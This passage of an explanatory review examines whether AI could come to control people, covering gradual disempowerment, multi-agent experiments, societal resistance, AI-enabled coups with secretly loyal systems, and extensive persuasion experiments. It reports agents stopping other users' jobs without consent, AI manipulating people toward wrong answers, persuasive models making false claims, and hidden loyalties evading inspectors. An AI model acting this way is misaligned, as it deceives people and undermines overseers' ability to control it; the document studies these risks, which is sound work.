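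A critic questioned the assumption that only one team survives, and asked whether human checks would slow B once or every week. In an invented example, suppose both teams start with equal resources and A grows by 10 per cent a week. If the checks hold B to 8 per cent, B has 28 per cent of the combined resources after a year and 13 per cent after two. If B instead loses three weeks of growth setting up the checks, and then grows as fast as A, it keeps 43 per cent indefinitely and people keep their control.

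Competition is therefore most dangerous where human involvement keeps slowing work down, for example if people had to approve decisions that AI could make in seconds. It is less dangerous where people can set the goals, let a loyal AI handle the details and check the results later. The critics think most work could be done this way. They see handing decisions to a loyal AI as harmless, or even as a gain in control, so long as people still decide what to do with the proceeds. But people could safely hand over decisions only if they had good evidence that the AI was loyal, and gathering that evidence might put them at a disadvantage against careless rivals who skip it.

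Agreements between rivals could remove the pressure, and one of the paper's co-authors accepted that the main question is how much such agreements would cost. Some would work only if nearly everyone joined. If half of the leading companies signed a treaty to keep people in charge and the other half refused, they would all still be competing.

Experiments with current AI agents show that agents loyal to their own users can still produce a poor result for the group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With the model Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while the single agent achieved 64 per cent. With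 Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent.

The cause was often that many agents did nothing, which is not the cause that the paper on gradual disempowerment emphasises. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Agents built on models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba were more aggressive and often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, but the groups in which this happened usually scored higher. Paliskara and colleagues also found that simple remedies worked. When they added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. But the researchers had the authority to appoint a leader, and nobody can do that for rival companies and countries.

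Similar AI systems can also produce a bad result by making the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 50 AI agents chose between roads. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the other almost empty. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. No agent was hostile, and the people had shorter trips because they could still choose differently.

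Neither experiment lasted long enough for anyone to lose power, so they support only the first part of the reply, that loyal AIs can, as a group, serve their users badly. The further claim, that even the most powerful people would lose control, has much less support. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that this outcome, if AI is loyal, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

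The same reviewer tried to construct a convincing version of this scenario and had to make the AI systems less loyal to their users. In this version, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several power blocs, and their systems don't seek power but don't fully serve their users either. The people who rely most on AI gain an advantage over others and adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, such as that an AI's own projects are as good a use of resources as any. They come to prefer AI that plays down the long-term risks. More careful people use AI less, so their share of wealth shrinks.

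*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as lasting only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. In the imagined country that lives on taxes from AI companies, the loss would not be lasting if voters could still elect a government able to break up the companies while keeping basic services running.

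## The view that AI will not end up in control

There are three independent reasons to think AI will not end up in control. People may be too hard to persuade, societies may resist before they become dependent, and if most people do lose power, it may pass to the owners of AI rather than to AI itself.

### People are hard to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much less gullible than most writers have assumed. In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* and an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he begins his case with evolution. Animals keep communicating only if both sides gain from it on average, because listeners who were usually harmed by listening would evolve to stop. Some gazelles, for example, jump on the spot in front of wild dogs. Only a healthy gazelle can do this, so the dogs can trust it as a sign of health. Chimpanzees have little reason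 to trust each other, and they generally ignore someone who tries to help them by pointing. People rely on what others tell them for almost everything, and Mercier thinks they could become so open only because they were also good at checking what they heard.

Mercier calls these checks *open vigilance*. People ask whether a message fits what they already believe and whether good arguments support it. They also ask whether the speaker is likely to know, cares about their interests and would face consequences for being wrong. If a claim clashes with their beliefs and they can't question the speaker, they mostly ignore it.

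This would explain why mass persuasion has a poor record. Mercier's examples include leaflets and automated calls in US presidential campaigns, which have a net effect close to zero, and Nazi propaganda, which barely affected its audience. Mercier thinks people go wrong more often by rejecting true messages than by accepting false ones.

Mercier also notes that people don't always act on what they say they believe. An employee who has seen the boss shredding suspicious documents tends to keep quiet out of fear, but people who say the CIA organised the September 11 attacks usually show no fear of the CIA. Likewise, many people who say they support an AI might not risk anything for it.

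In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible. They point out that one well-known set of tests asked people only to change an opinion or make a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity.

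The record of mass persuasion may be a poor guide to AI, however, because a chatbot, unlike a leaflet, can answer questions. Mercier thinks strong arguments produce the most dramatic changes of mind. According to *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), which sets out the same theory, earned trust and good arguments are the two things that can get people to accept a message they would otherwise reject. AI may be able to supply both. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after a conversation with an AI. The figure was between 24 and 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders.

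AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children, which makes it harder to believe that human persuaders are near a natural limit on persuasion. This doesn't refute the prediction about self-interest, since many people are glad to give to charity.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people check their sources when the source is an AI. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. The AI had a record of arguing for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed an AI with a good record 67 per cent of the time and one with a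 bad record 21 per cent of the time. Among those who never learned the answers, a consistently wrong AI still persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, and a consistently right one did no better, at 38 per cent. In another of the paper's experiments, participants followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent.

The researchers had chosen questions that people were unsure about, so participants had few firm beliefs to check the AI's claims against. When participants were very confident, the AI was more persuasive when arguing for true answers than for false ones, as Mercier's theory predicts. The experiments suggest that vigilance works when people know the subject or soon see the result. But someone who asks an AI which of two economic policies is better may never find out whether the answer was right.

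Mercier writes that changing people's minds takes long-established trust, proven expertise and sound arguments. *Book Review*, a critical essay on Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday*, argues that he underestimates how well self-interested deception can work. An AI could earn trust honestly for years and exploit it later.

*Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, an online review, concludes that a misaligned AI would not find it easy to manipulate people reliably. It also calls for more research on dependence and the long-term influence of AI companions. Mercier's argument is least reassuring about dependence, because vigilance protects people only from influence they have a reason to resist. A company that replaces its staff with AI to save money, for example, can become dependent on it without being tricked.

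### Societies push back

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the many feedback loops in the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues all make matters worse. In such a scenario, lay-offs weaken voters, which makes the next lay-offs easier. Real societies also have loops that work the other way. Lay-offs make people angry enough to organise, and employers or governments may then slow or reverse the lay-offs. A scenario without such loops is almost bound to end badly.

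Jedlička's main historical examples of resistance are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than those workers were. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI. Psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom try to win it back, so an AI that managed people's lives too closely might drive them away.

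People also react to what they expect AI to do. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. A prediction that AI will take over could have the opposite effect and prevent a takeover, if enough people believe it and act to stop AI. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development, which could happen well before AI is capable of taking over. The reactions would differ between the United States, China and the European Union, so Jedlička doubts that people would lose influence everywhere and permanently.

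Kulveit and colleagues do briefly consider resistance, and they expect that security forces equipped with AI could hold back a revolution. There is some historical support for this, since people have often resisted disruptive technology without reliably succeeding. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only a brief direct effect. Later workers' movements won more, largely because strikes could stop production, but automation would take that power away. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still need people.

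Jedlička's discussion of railways supports both sides. The British Parliament settled a dispute over rival track widths in the Gauge Act of 1846, which shows that politics can direct a technology. But once a country has built its railways to one width, changing the width is expensive. Early decisions about AI could be just as hard to reverse.

Jedlička also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend AI because their jobs and businesses depend on it. A misaligned AI would then have political allies without having to recruit them. Jedlička adds that an advanced AI might be able to predict, start or steer social upheavals. A revolt could also fail and leave the existing order stronger for decades. The critique therefore gives a reason to think people are less likely to lose power smoothly, without a conflict, but it doesn't show that they would win one.

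### Slow adoption and human oversight

Narayanan and Kapoor think society will have time to adapt, because inventing a technology is much faster than putting it to use. Companies have to turn AI models into products, and organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around production lines. The gains did not appear in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to make each version safe enough to test on harder roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too.

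Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence assume that very capable systems will become powerful, and try to make sure those systems have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. For example, a company can audit its AI, give it access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs.

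They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and overseeing them, much as factory workers went from manual labour to running machines. They don't think a person should approve every decision, because that person would probably end up approving them without checking, or the company would lose to a less careful rival. But competition would still encourage human oversight, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks.

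Narayanan and Kapoor also describe social media as a case in which competition did not reward caution. People have blamed its recommendation algorithms for many harms, but it is difficult to prove that an algorithm caused any one of them, and regulators have been slow to act. Gradual changes in belief or losses of skill are more like these harms than like a car crash, so the market pressure that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would be weak in cases of persuasion and dependence. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although control of armed force could decide who wins a serious conflict.

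Kapoor and Narayanan have since qualified the argument. In May 2026 they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter named after the essay. Thompson agreed that AI would change jobs slowly but thought its dangers were abnormal. They explained that slow adoption was never their reason for expecting society to cope with misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. A misaligned AI that recruited helpers through an ordinary chatbot wouldn't have to wait either.

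In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a sharp break with the past. Such a break could come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Narayanan took this possibility seriously but was "not particularly losing sleep over it".

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that they expected AI to keep improving quickly. They still saw institutions as a source of stability, but thought that adapting to advanced AI would require "dramatic institutional change". The original essay had argued that people could stay in control without drastic policies. The two statements are compatible, but the newer one makes human control depend on reforms that governments may not carry out.

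Critics of the essay question what slow adoption proves. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI wouldn't be similar to earlier technologies just because its effects arrived gradually at first. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. If it will, jobs overseeing AI would be no safer than other jobs, and people would keep them only if laws or customs required it. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice gradual disempowerment, but they would still have to act on it.

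### Control by the people who own AI

Most people could lose influence without AI gaining it. Companies decide how to train and instruct their AI systems, so the power of those systems may belong to whoever owns and directs them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, concentration of power and mass surveillance are far more important than catastrophic misalignment, because the first two result from people using AI to pursue their own interests. Jedlička notes that a handful of corporations already control leading AI research.

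The owners also influence what AI systems say. Jedlička cites reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests, in line with Chinese rules on AI, and mentions that Elon Musk has promoted the chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an article about advertising in chatbots, asks whether a model's political answers could depend on its owners' bias or on which party had paid the company.

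Suppose voters have to decide whether to break up the largest AI companies, and both campaigns use the same company's model. The company lets the model argue against the break-up as forcefully as it can, but has it give the other campaign only short, balanced answers. Even if the model never said anything false, the campaign for the break-up would get much weaker arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues warn more generally that persuasion contests could depend on who has the most powerful AI, so a campaign might beat rivals with a stronger case. If the model decided the vote, the company would have won by using the AI as a tool.

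The most extreme version of this argument is about coups. A coup has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace reluctant soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that they seemed to serve the army or a ministry while working for somebody else. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use its skill at strategy, hacking and persuasion against everyone else.

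A dictator who took power this way would have control as long as the AI systems obeyed. But the coup could also make it easier for AI to take control later, because once the ruler had replaced the army with AI, nobody would be left who could enforce an order the AI refused. The ruler would depend on the system as completely as the town council that can no longer write its own budget.

A misaligned AI would also have fewer people to win over, perhaps only the dictator and a few advisers. And if inspectors couldn't tell that a system was secretly loyal to a particular person, they probably wouldn't notice that it had aims of its own either.

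The owners of AI systems would have strong reasons to stop them from taking control, and enough money to test them thoroughly, keep some human staff and have rival AIs check each other. But an owner competing with others, or in the middle of a coup, might skip these precautions. AI could therefore still gain control under human ownership, depending on whether the owners can tell what their systems are doing and can still stop them.

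### Questions that divide the three views

Much of the disagreement between the three views is about facts that researchers could investigate:

- *Can AI get people to act against their own interests, and do the effects last?* If AI changes opinions but rarely gets people to make sacrifices, it would struggle to gain power by persuasion. People could still become dependent on it.
- *Does AI persuade people as well outside experiments?* In daily life people can ignore a message or ask someone else, and Mercier's theory predicts much smaller effects there unless AI has earned their trust.
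- *Do AI systems manipulate people without instructions to do so, and do any of them pursue aims of their own?* An AI takeover through influence requires such aims, but gradual disempowerment does not.
- *Does relying on AI make people worse at noticing its mistakes?* If it does, the vigilance that Mercier describes would weaken as people used AI more.
- *Could companies and governments still give up AI at a cost they would accept?* Jedlička's argument requires people to push back while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues fear that competition would make giving up AI too expensive.
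- *Could anyone keep control without violence if many people resisted?* Jedlička expects serious conflict, whereas in the gradual scenarios people mostly go along with the change.
- *Can owners, inspectors and courts find out whom an AI system really serves?* If they can, some people are likely to stay in control, though perhaps very few. If they can't, even the owners could lose it.

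## How persuasive current AI systems are in experiments

Experiments with tens of thousands of participants have measured how much current AI systems can change what people believe or do. AI typically moves political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, but most of the effect fades within months.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI can raise support for free bus travel. They recruit volunteers online and ask each one how far they agree with the policy, from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign some volunteers to talk with an AI that argues for free buses. The rest, the control group, either have no conversation or chat with an AI about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates the policy again. If the average rating is 58 among people who talked to the persuasive AI and 50 in the control group, the AI has caused a shift of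 8 *percentage points*.

The researchers need a control group because people's ratings change even without an AI conversation. Somebody might rate free buses at 40, then at 45 after a minute's thought. Random assignment spreads such people evenly between the groups, so a large difference between the averages almost certainly comes from the conversation. The method measures only the average effect, because nobody can tell how any one volunteer would have answered without the AI.

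To test whether AI persuades better than people do, researchers must also have some volunteers talk to human persuaders. The result depends heavily on who those people are and how hard they try.

### What makes an AI more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

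Conversation persuaded people more than a fixed text did. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 2.9 points more. With the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points, and conversation added 3.6.

The researchers also varied the models, their training and their instructions:

| Change | Effect on the shift, in points |
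|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| Open models send the most promising of at least 12 draft replies | +2.3 |
| Open models learn to imitate successful conversations | No clear gain |
| The AI receives information about the participant | +0.4 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 |

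The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in *post-training*, the further training a model gets after it has learnt from large amounts of text. The difference in persuasiveness between them was slightly larger than the gain the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. So a company could make its AI considerably more persuasive without making it bigger, and might do so unintentionally.

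The researchers trained a second model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would change someone's mind. They used it to choose the best of many drafts, a method Burtell and Woodside had predicted would benefit AI. This made an open model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest commercial models would therefore not stop people from getting persuasive AI elsewhere. The same method added only 0.6 points on average to models that companies had already refined.

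Information about the participants, such as their age, party and reasons for their opinion, did very little to make the AI more persuasive. This supports the doubt in *levels of superpersuasion* that tailoring a message to each person would work much better than a good general message.

Instructing the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their experiences, did worse than that basic instruction. These techniques may work better when people use them than when machines do, for example if listeners doubt that a machine has empathy.

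Persuasive models were also less accurate. Fact-checking software, which the researchers tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all the AI's claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62 per cent of claims as accurate when the model was instructed to focus on information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

The false claims were probably a by-product of this approach, not the reason it worked. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute, which led the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker ones. If so, an AI with a larger stock of reliable facts could persuade just as well without the errors.

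Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. They also estimated that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

### AI against expert humans

That study had no human persuaders. An overlapping team, Hackenburg and colleagues, added them in four further experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. Software randomly matched each participant with an AI or a person who was logged in at the time. The pair discussed one of ten UK policies by text, usually for about 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a person. Nobody could copy and paste, so the human persuaders could not paste in AI-written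 text.

The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They paid the best persuaders in most groups prizes of up to £1,000, and paid some persuaders a bonus per conversation based on how they compared with the AI. One group had qualified through a four-round tournament among 1,154 people. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which policies to argue. The canvassers, from a professional fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

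| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
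| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's view, and see what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims. Their results improved by about one point, which could be chance.

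The researchers found no convincing evidence of exceptional individuals among the human persuaders. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average in those experiments. AI was also more persuasive than humans on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its advantage was larger among people who knew less about the issue, but was still 5.4 points among the better informed.

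These results leave little doubt that AI can beat skilled strangers in a typed argument about policy. But they don't cover the people who probably influence others most in daily life, such as family doctors and friends, who start with trust that no debater had. Salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also have done better than the debaters. The participants never met face to face, where rapport and standing may count for more.

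### Why the AI won

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI replied with 294 words in under a second. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models wait 92 seconds and write about as much as a debater. The estimated difference between these models and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

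Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learnt, each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only six or seven points, and participants found it more human than before.

Slowing the AI down mainly reduced its *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in claim density accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for claim density, there was no longer a clear difference in persuasiveness between people and AI.

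The experiment shows that the AI's lead came from speed and length, but it's less certain that the claims were the cause. The restriction changed message length, waiting time and number of claims together, and the link across the 13 groups is a correlation. Hackenburg and colleagues mention several ways more claims could help. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, or people might treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case.

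These explanations have different implications for control, because someone who finds the one argument that matters to them and thinks it over has been persuaded rationally, while someone impressed by the length of the list has not. At two or three new claims a minute, few people could check much of what they read, even if every claim was true.

Participants were very poor at noticing errors. Their sense of whether their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants felt they had learnt as much from either. The open vigilance Mercier describes seems to have given them little protection against false claims.

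In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while talking to an AI or a paid human who tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. The AI succeeded more often in both directions, raising people's scores when it argued for right answers and lowering them when it argued for wrong ones. If ordinary skill in argument works for either side, an AI with hidden aims would not need a special talent for lying.

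### Voters and candidates

People might be harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. Hause Lin and colleagues examined this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), with experiments before national elections in three countries. In the US experiment, about 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

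Support for the AI's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to a commentary published with the study (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The AI was most effective with people who had opposed its candidate. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that Trump supporters shifted almost 4 points towards Harris, and that opposing voters in Canada and Poland shifted by up to 10 points. In those two countries, about one person in ten changed how they said they would vote.

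The American effect may be smaller because people already knew the candidates well. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues cite research on human campaigns in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. Consistent with this, another experiment by Lin and colleagues found that an AI moved opinions by more than 10 points when it discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, a subject on which fewer people probably had fixed views.

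Arguments about facts and policy were again more persuasive than arguments about personality. In all three countries, the AI made more inaccurate claims when it supported right-wing candidates, even though the researchers had told it to be factual. A model's errors could therefore favour one side without anyone intending it.

### From opinions to money

Opinion experiments may exaggerate what AI can get people to do, because it is easy to tell a researcher that you agree. Earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that AI's effects on opinions and on actions could be unrelated, and that information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting political action.

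In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to an AI that tried to persuade them to donate, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity, or, in the control group, to an AI about something unrelated. The persuasive AI focused on what each donation would achieve. People who talked to the canvassers gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to the persuasive AI gave about 21 pence more. Most of the AI's advantage over the canvassers came from larger gifts, though it also persuaded more people to give something.

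This is better evidence of influence than a rating, because people gave up money they could have kept. But the sum was tiny, and the researchers had just given it to them. The AI also didn't have to overcome a serious objection or a conflict of interest, as an AI recruiting helpers for its own aims might.

### How long the effects last

An AI that needed supporters for years would gain little from changing their minds for a week. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recontacted some participants a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month.

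The longest follow-up comes from the contest with expert humans. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 did. Among them, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI remained 1.5 points ahead.

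The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, and the AI's remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere between 0.4 and 3.3 points. Still, some of the persuasion must have been real, because people who had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear would have had little reason to keep doing so for months.

The effect on donations did not last. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' earlier appeal detectably changed how much they gave.

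Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI's persuasive effect was no more short-lived than that of humans. Of the AI's effect, 14 per cent remained, compared with 5 per cent of the humans'. Other findings might suggest that AI's effects should fade faster, since Tomaino has found that people argue back less with an AI than with a person, and psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much scrutiny tend not to last. Hackenburg and colleagues also considered whether the AI's long, rapid messages had left participants less chance to think of objections.

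A single conversation is thus a weak basis for lasting power. But an AI could talk to the same person every day, and none of these experiments shows what effect that would have.

### Why results differ between studies

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* and found that AI and people were about equally persuasive on average. Individual results varied widely with the AI model, the format and the topic. Most of the models were older than those that beat the debaters.

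Models still differ widely in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in the United States, using two policies: a higher minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status. In the later of its two experiments, each AI argued against the participant's existing view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved an estimated 18.7 per cent of people to its side, compared with 15.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5, 14.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 and 11.8 per cent for xAI's Grok 4. The overall estimates are imprecise, but the order was the same for both policies.

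Chen and colleagues also found that instructing models to use information, which had worked well in the British experiments, did not help overall. It made Claude somewhat more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 per cent. Without the instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to do something, such as sign a petition or call a politician, and conversations with such appeals tended to change people's minds more. Explicit sources and numbers made no clear difference.

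This result weakens the case that facts are always the best method, but it doesn't refute the findings on claim density, because Chen and colleagues rated how prominent sources and numbers were in a conversation and did not count the claims. They also did not assign the appeals at random. An AI may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already starting to agree, in which case the agreement would have led to the appeal rather than the other way around.

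*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The larger British study also found only a very small benefit from tailoring, but conversation beat a fixed message there by about three points. That study was better able to detect a difference of this size, and its conversations allowed up to ten exchanges.

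How persuasive AI seems can also depend on what it is compared with. Chen and colleagues compared AI with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. On immigration, an AI conversation raised the share of people supporting the policy by 20.3 percentage points and a video by 13.5. But the AI had far more time to make its case, typically writing more than 600 words over seven exchanges. The comparison helps a campaign choose between the two, but it doesn't show that AI argues better than the person in the video. The contest with debaters is fairer in this respect, although the AI still wrote several times as much as they did.

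People's beliefs about an AI may also affect how persuasive it is. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. Participants in the contest with debaters did not know whether they were talking to a machine, so they had less opportunity to be suspicious of whoever had built it. But a label may not be enough to make people suspicious. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

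### What a ten-point shift means

An average shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale doesn't show how many people changed sides. Suppose people below 50 oppose a policy and people above 50 support it. If everyone moves from 20 to 30, they all still oppose the policy. If everyone moves from 45 to 55, they all change sides. If one person in five moves from 30 to 80 and nobody else moves, only that fifth changes sides. The average shift is 10 points in all three cases.

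Chen and colleagues counted people who crossed the line, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people moved on average. So the 18.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't mean that it was more persuasive than the AI that moved people about 13 points and beat the debaters.

A 10-point effect from one conversation is large for politics. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point, and even an effect that small can decide a close election. But a conversation only affects the people who have it, and most voters may never agree to one.

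The effect is modest compared with what the takeover argument requires, since someone whose support for rail nationalisation rises from 45 to 55 has not become the AI's follower. Judging by these experiments alone, current AI is somewhat more persuasive than the best people available for hire, because it writes more and faster. Nothing in the results resembles the hypnotic persuasion that some extreme forecasts describe.

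### An experiment that would test for stronger influence

To find out whether AI could gain more influence over people, researchers would need to repeat the conversations in these experiments over months and ask participants for something they did not want to give.

Repeated conversations might only restore an effect that had faded, or each might add to the last. Suppose a monthly conversation always adds 13 points, and 40 per cent of the total remains by the next one, roughly as in the one-month follow-up with GPT-4o. The shift would be 13 points after the first conversation, about 18 after the second and 20 after the third, eventually levelling off just below 22. If repetition only restored the original effect, the shift would be 13 points after every conversation. Researchers could easily tell these results apart, because about 1,000 conversations by the debaters were enough to reduce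 the margin of error on the AI's lead to 1.5 points.

Participants would rank ten causes at the start and could earn £50 during the study. After six months, the AI would try to persuade them to give all of it to the cause they had ranked last. For comparison, some participants would have had the same number of conversations with a trained human persuader, and others would have talked to the AI about unrelated subjects. For another group, a rival AI would argue the opposite case after each conversation. All participants would know when they were talking to a machine. Six months after their decision, the researchers would ask them again whether they regretted it.

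If the AI persuaded many more people to give up the £50 than the human persuaders did, even after those people had heard from its rival, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion against self-interest. If people only rated the cause more highly and kept the money, AI would still appear to be very good at arguing but to have little power over what people do.

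## Whether AI persuasion works outside experiments

Nobody has shown that AI persuasion changed the result of an election or any other large public decision. One likely reason is that few people outside an experiment will hold a long conversation with an AI that is trying to change their mind. Few researchers have measured how such conversations affect the people who do have them.

### Three explanations for the gap

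Three writers reviewed the evidence between September and November 2026. All accept that AI persuades well in experiments, but they disagree about why its effects are so hard to see elsewhere.

Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. To show how modest the ten-point shift in the large British study is, Simon compares it to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, while still preferring wine.

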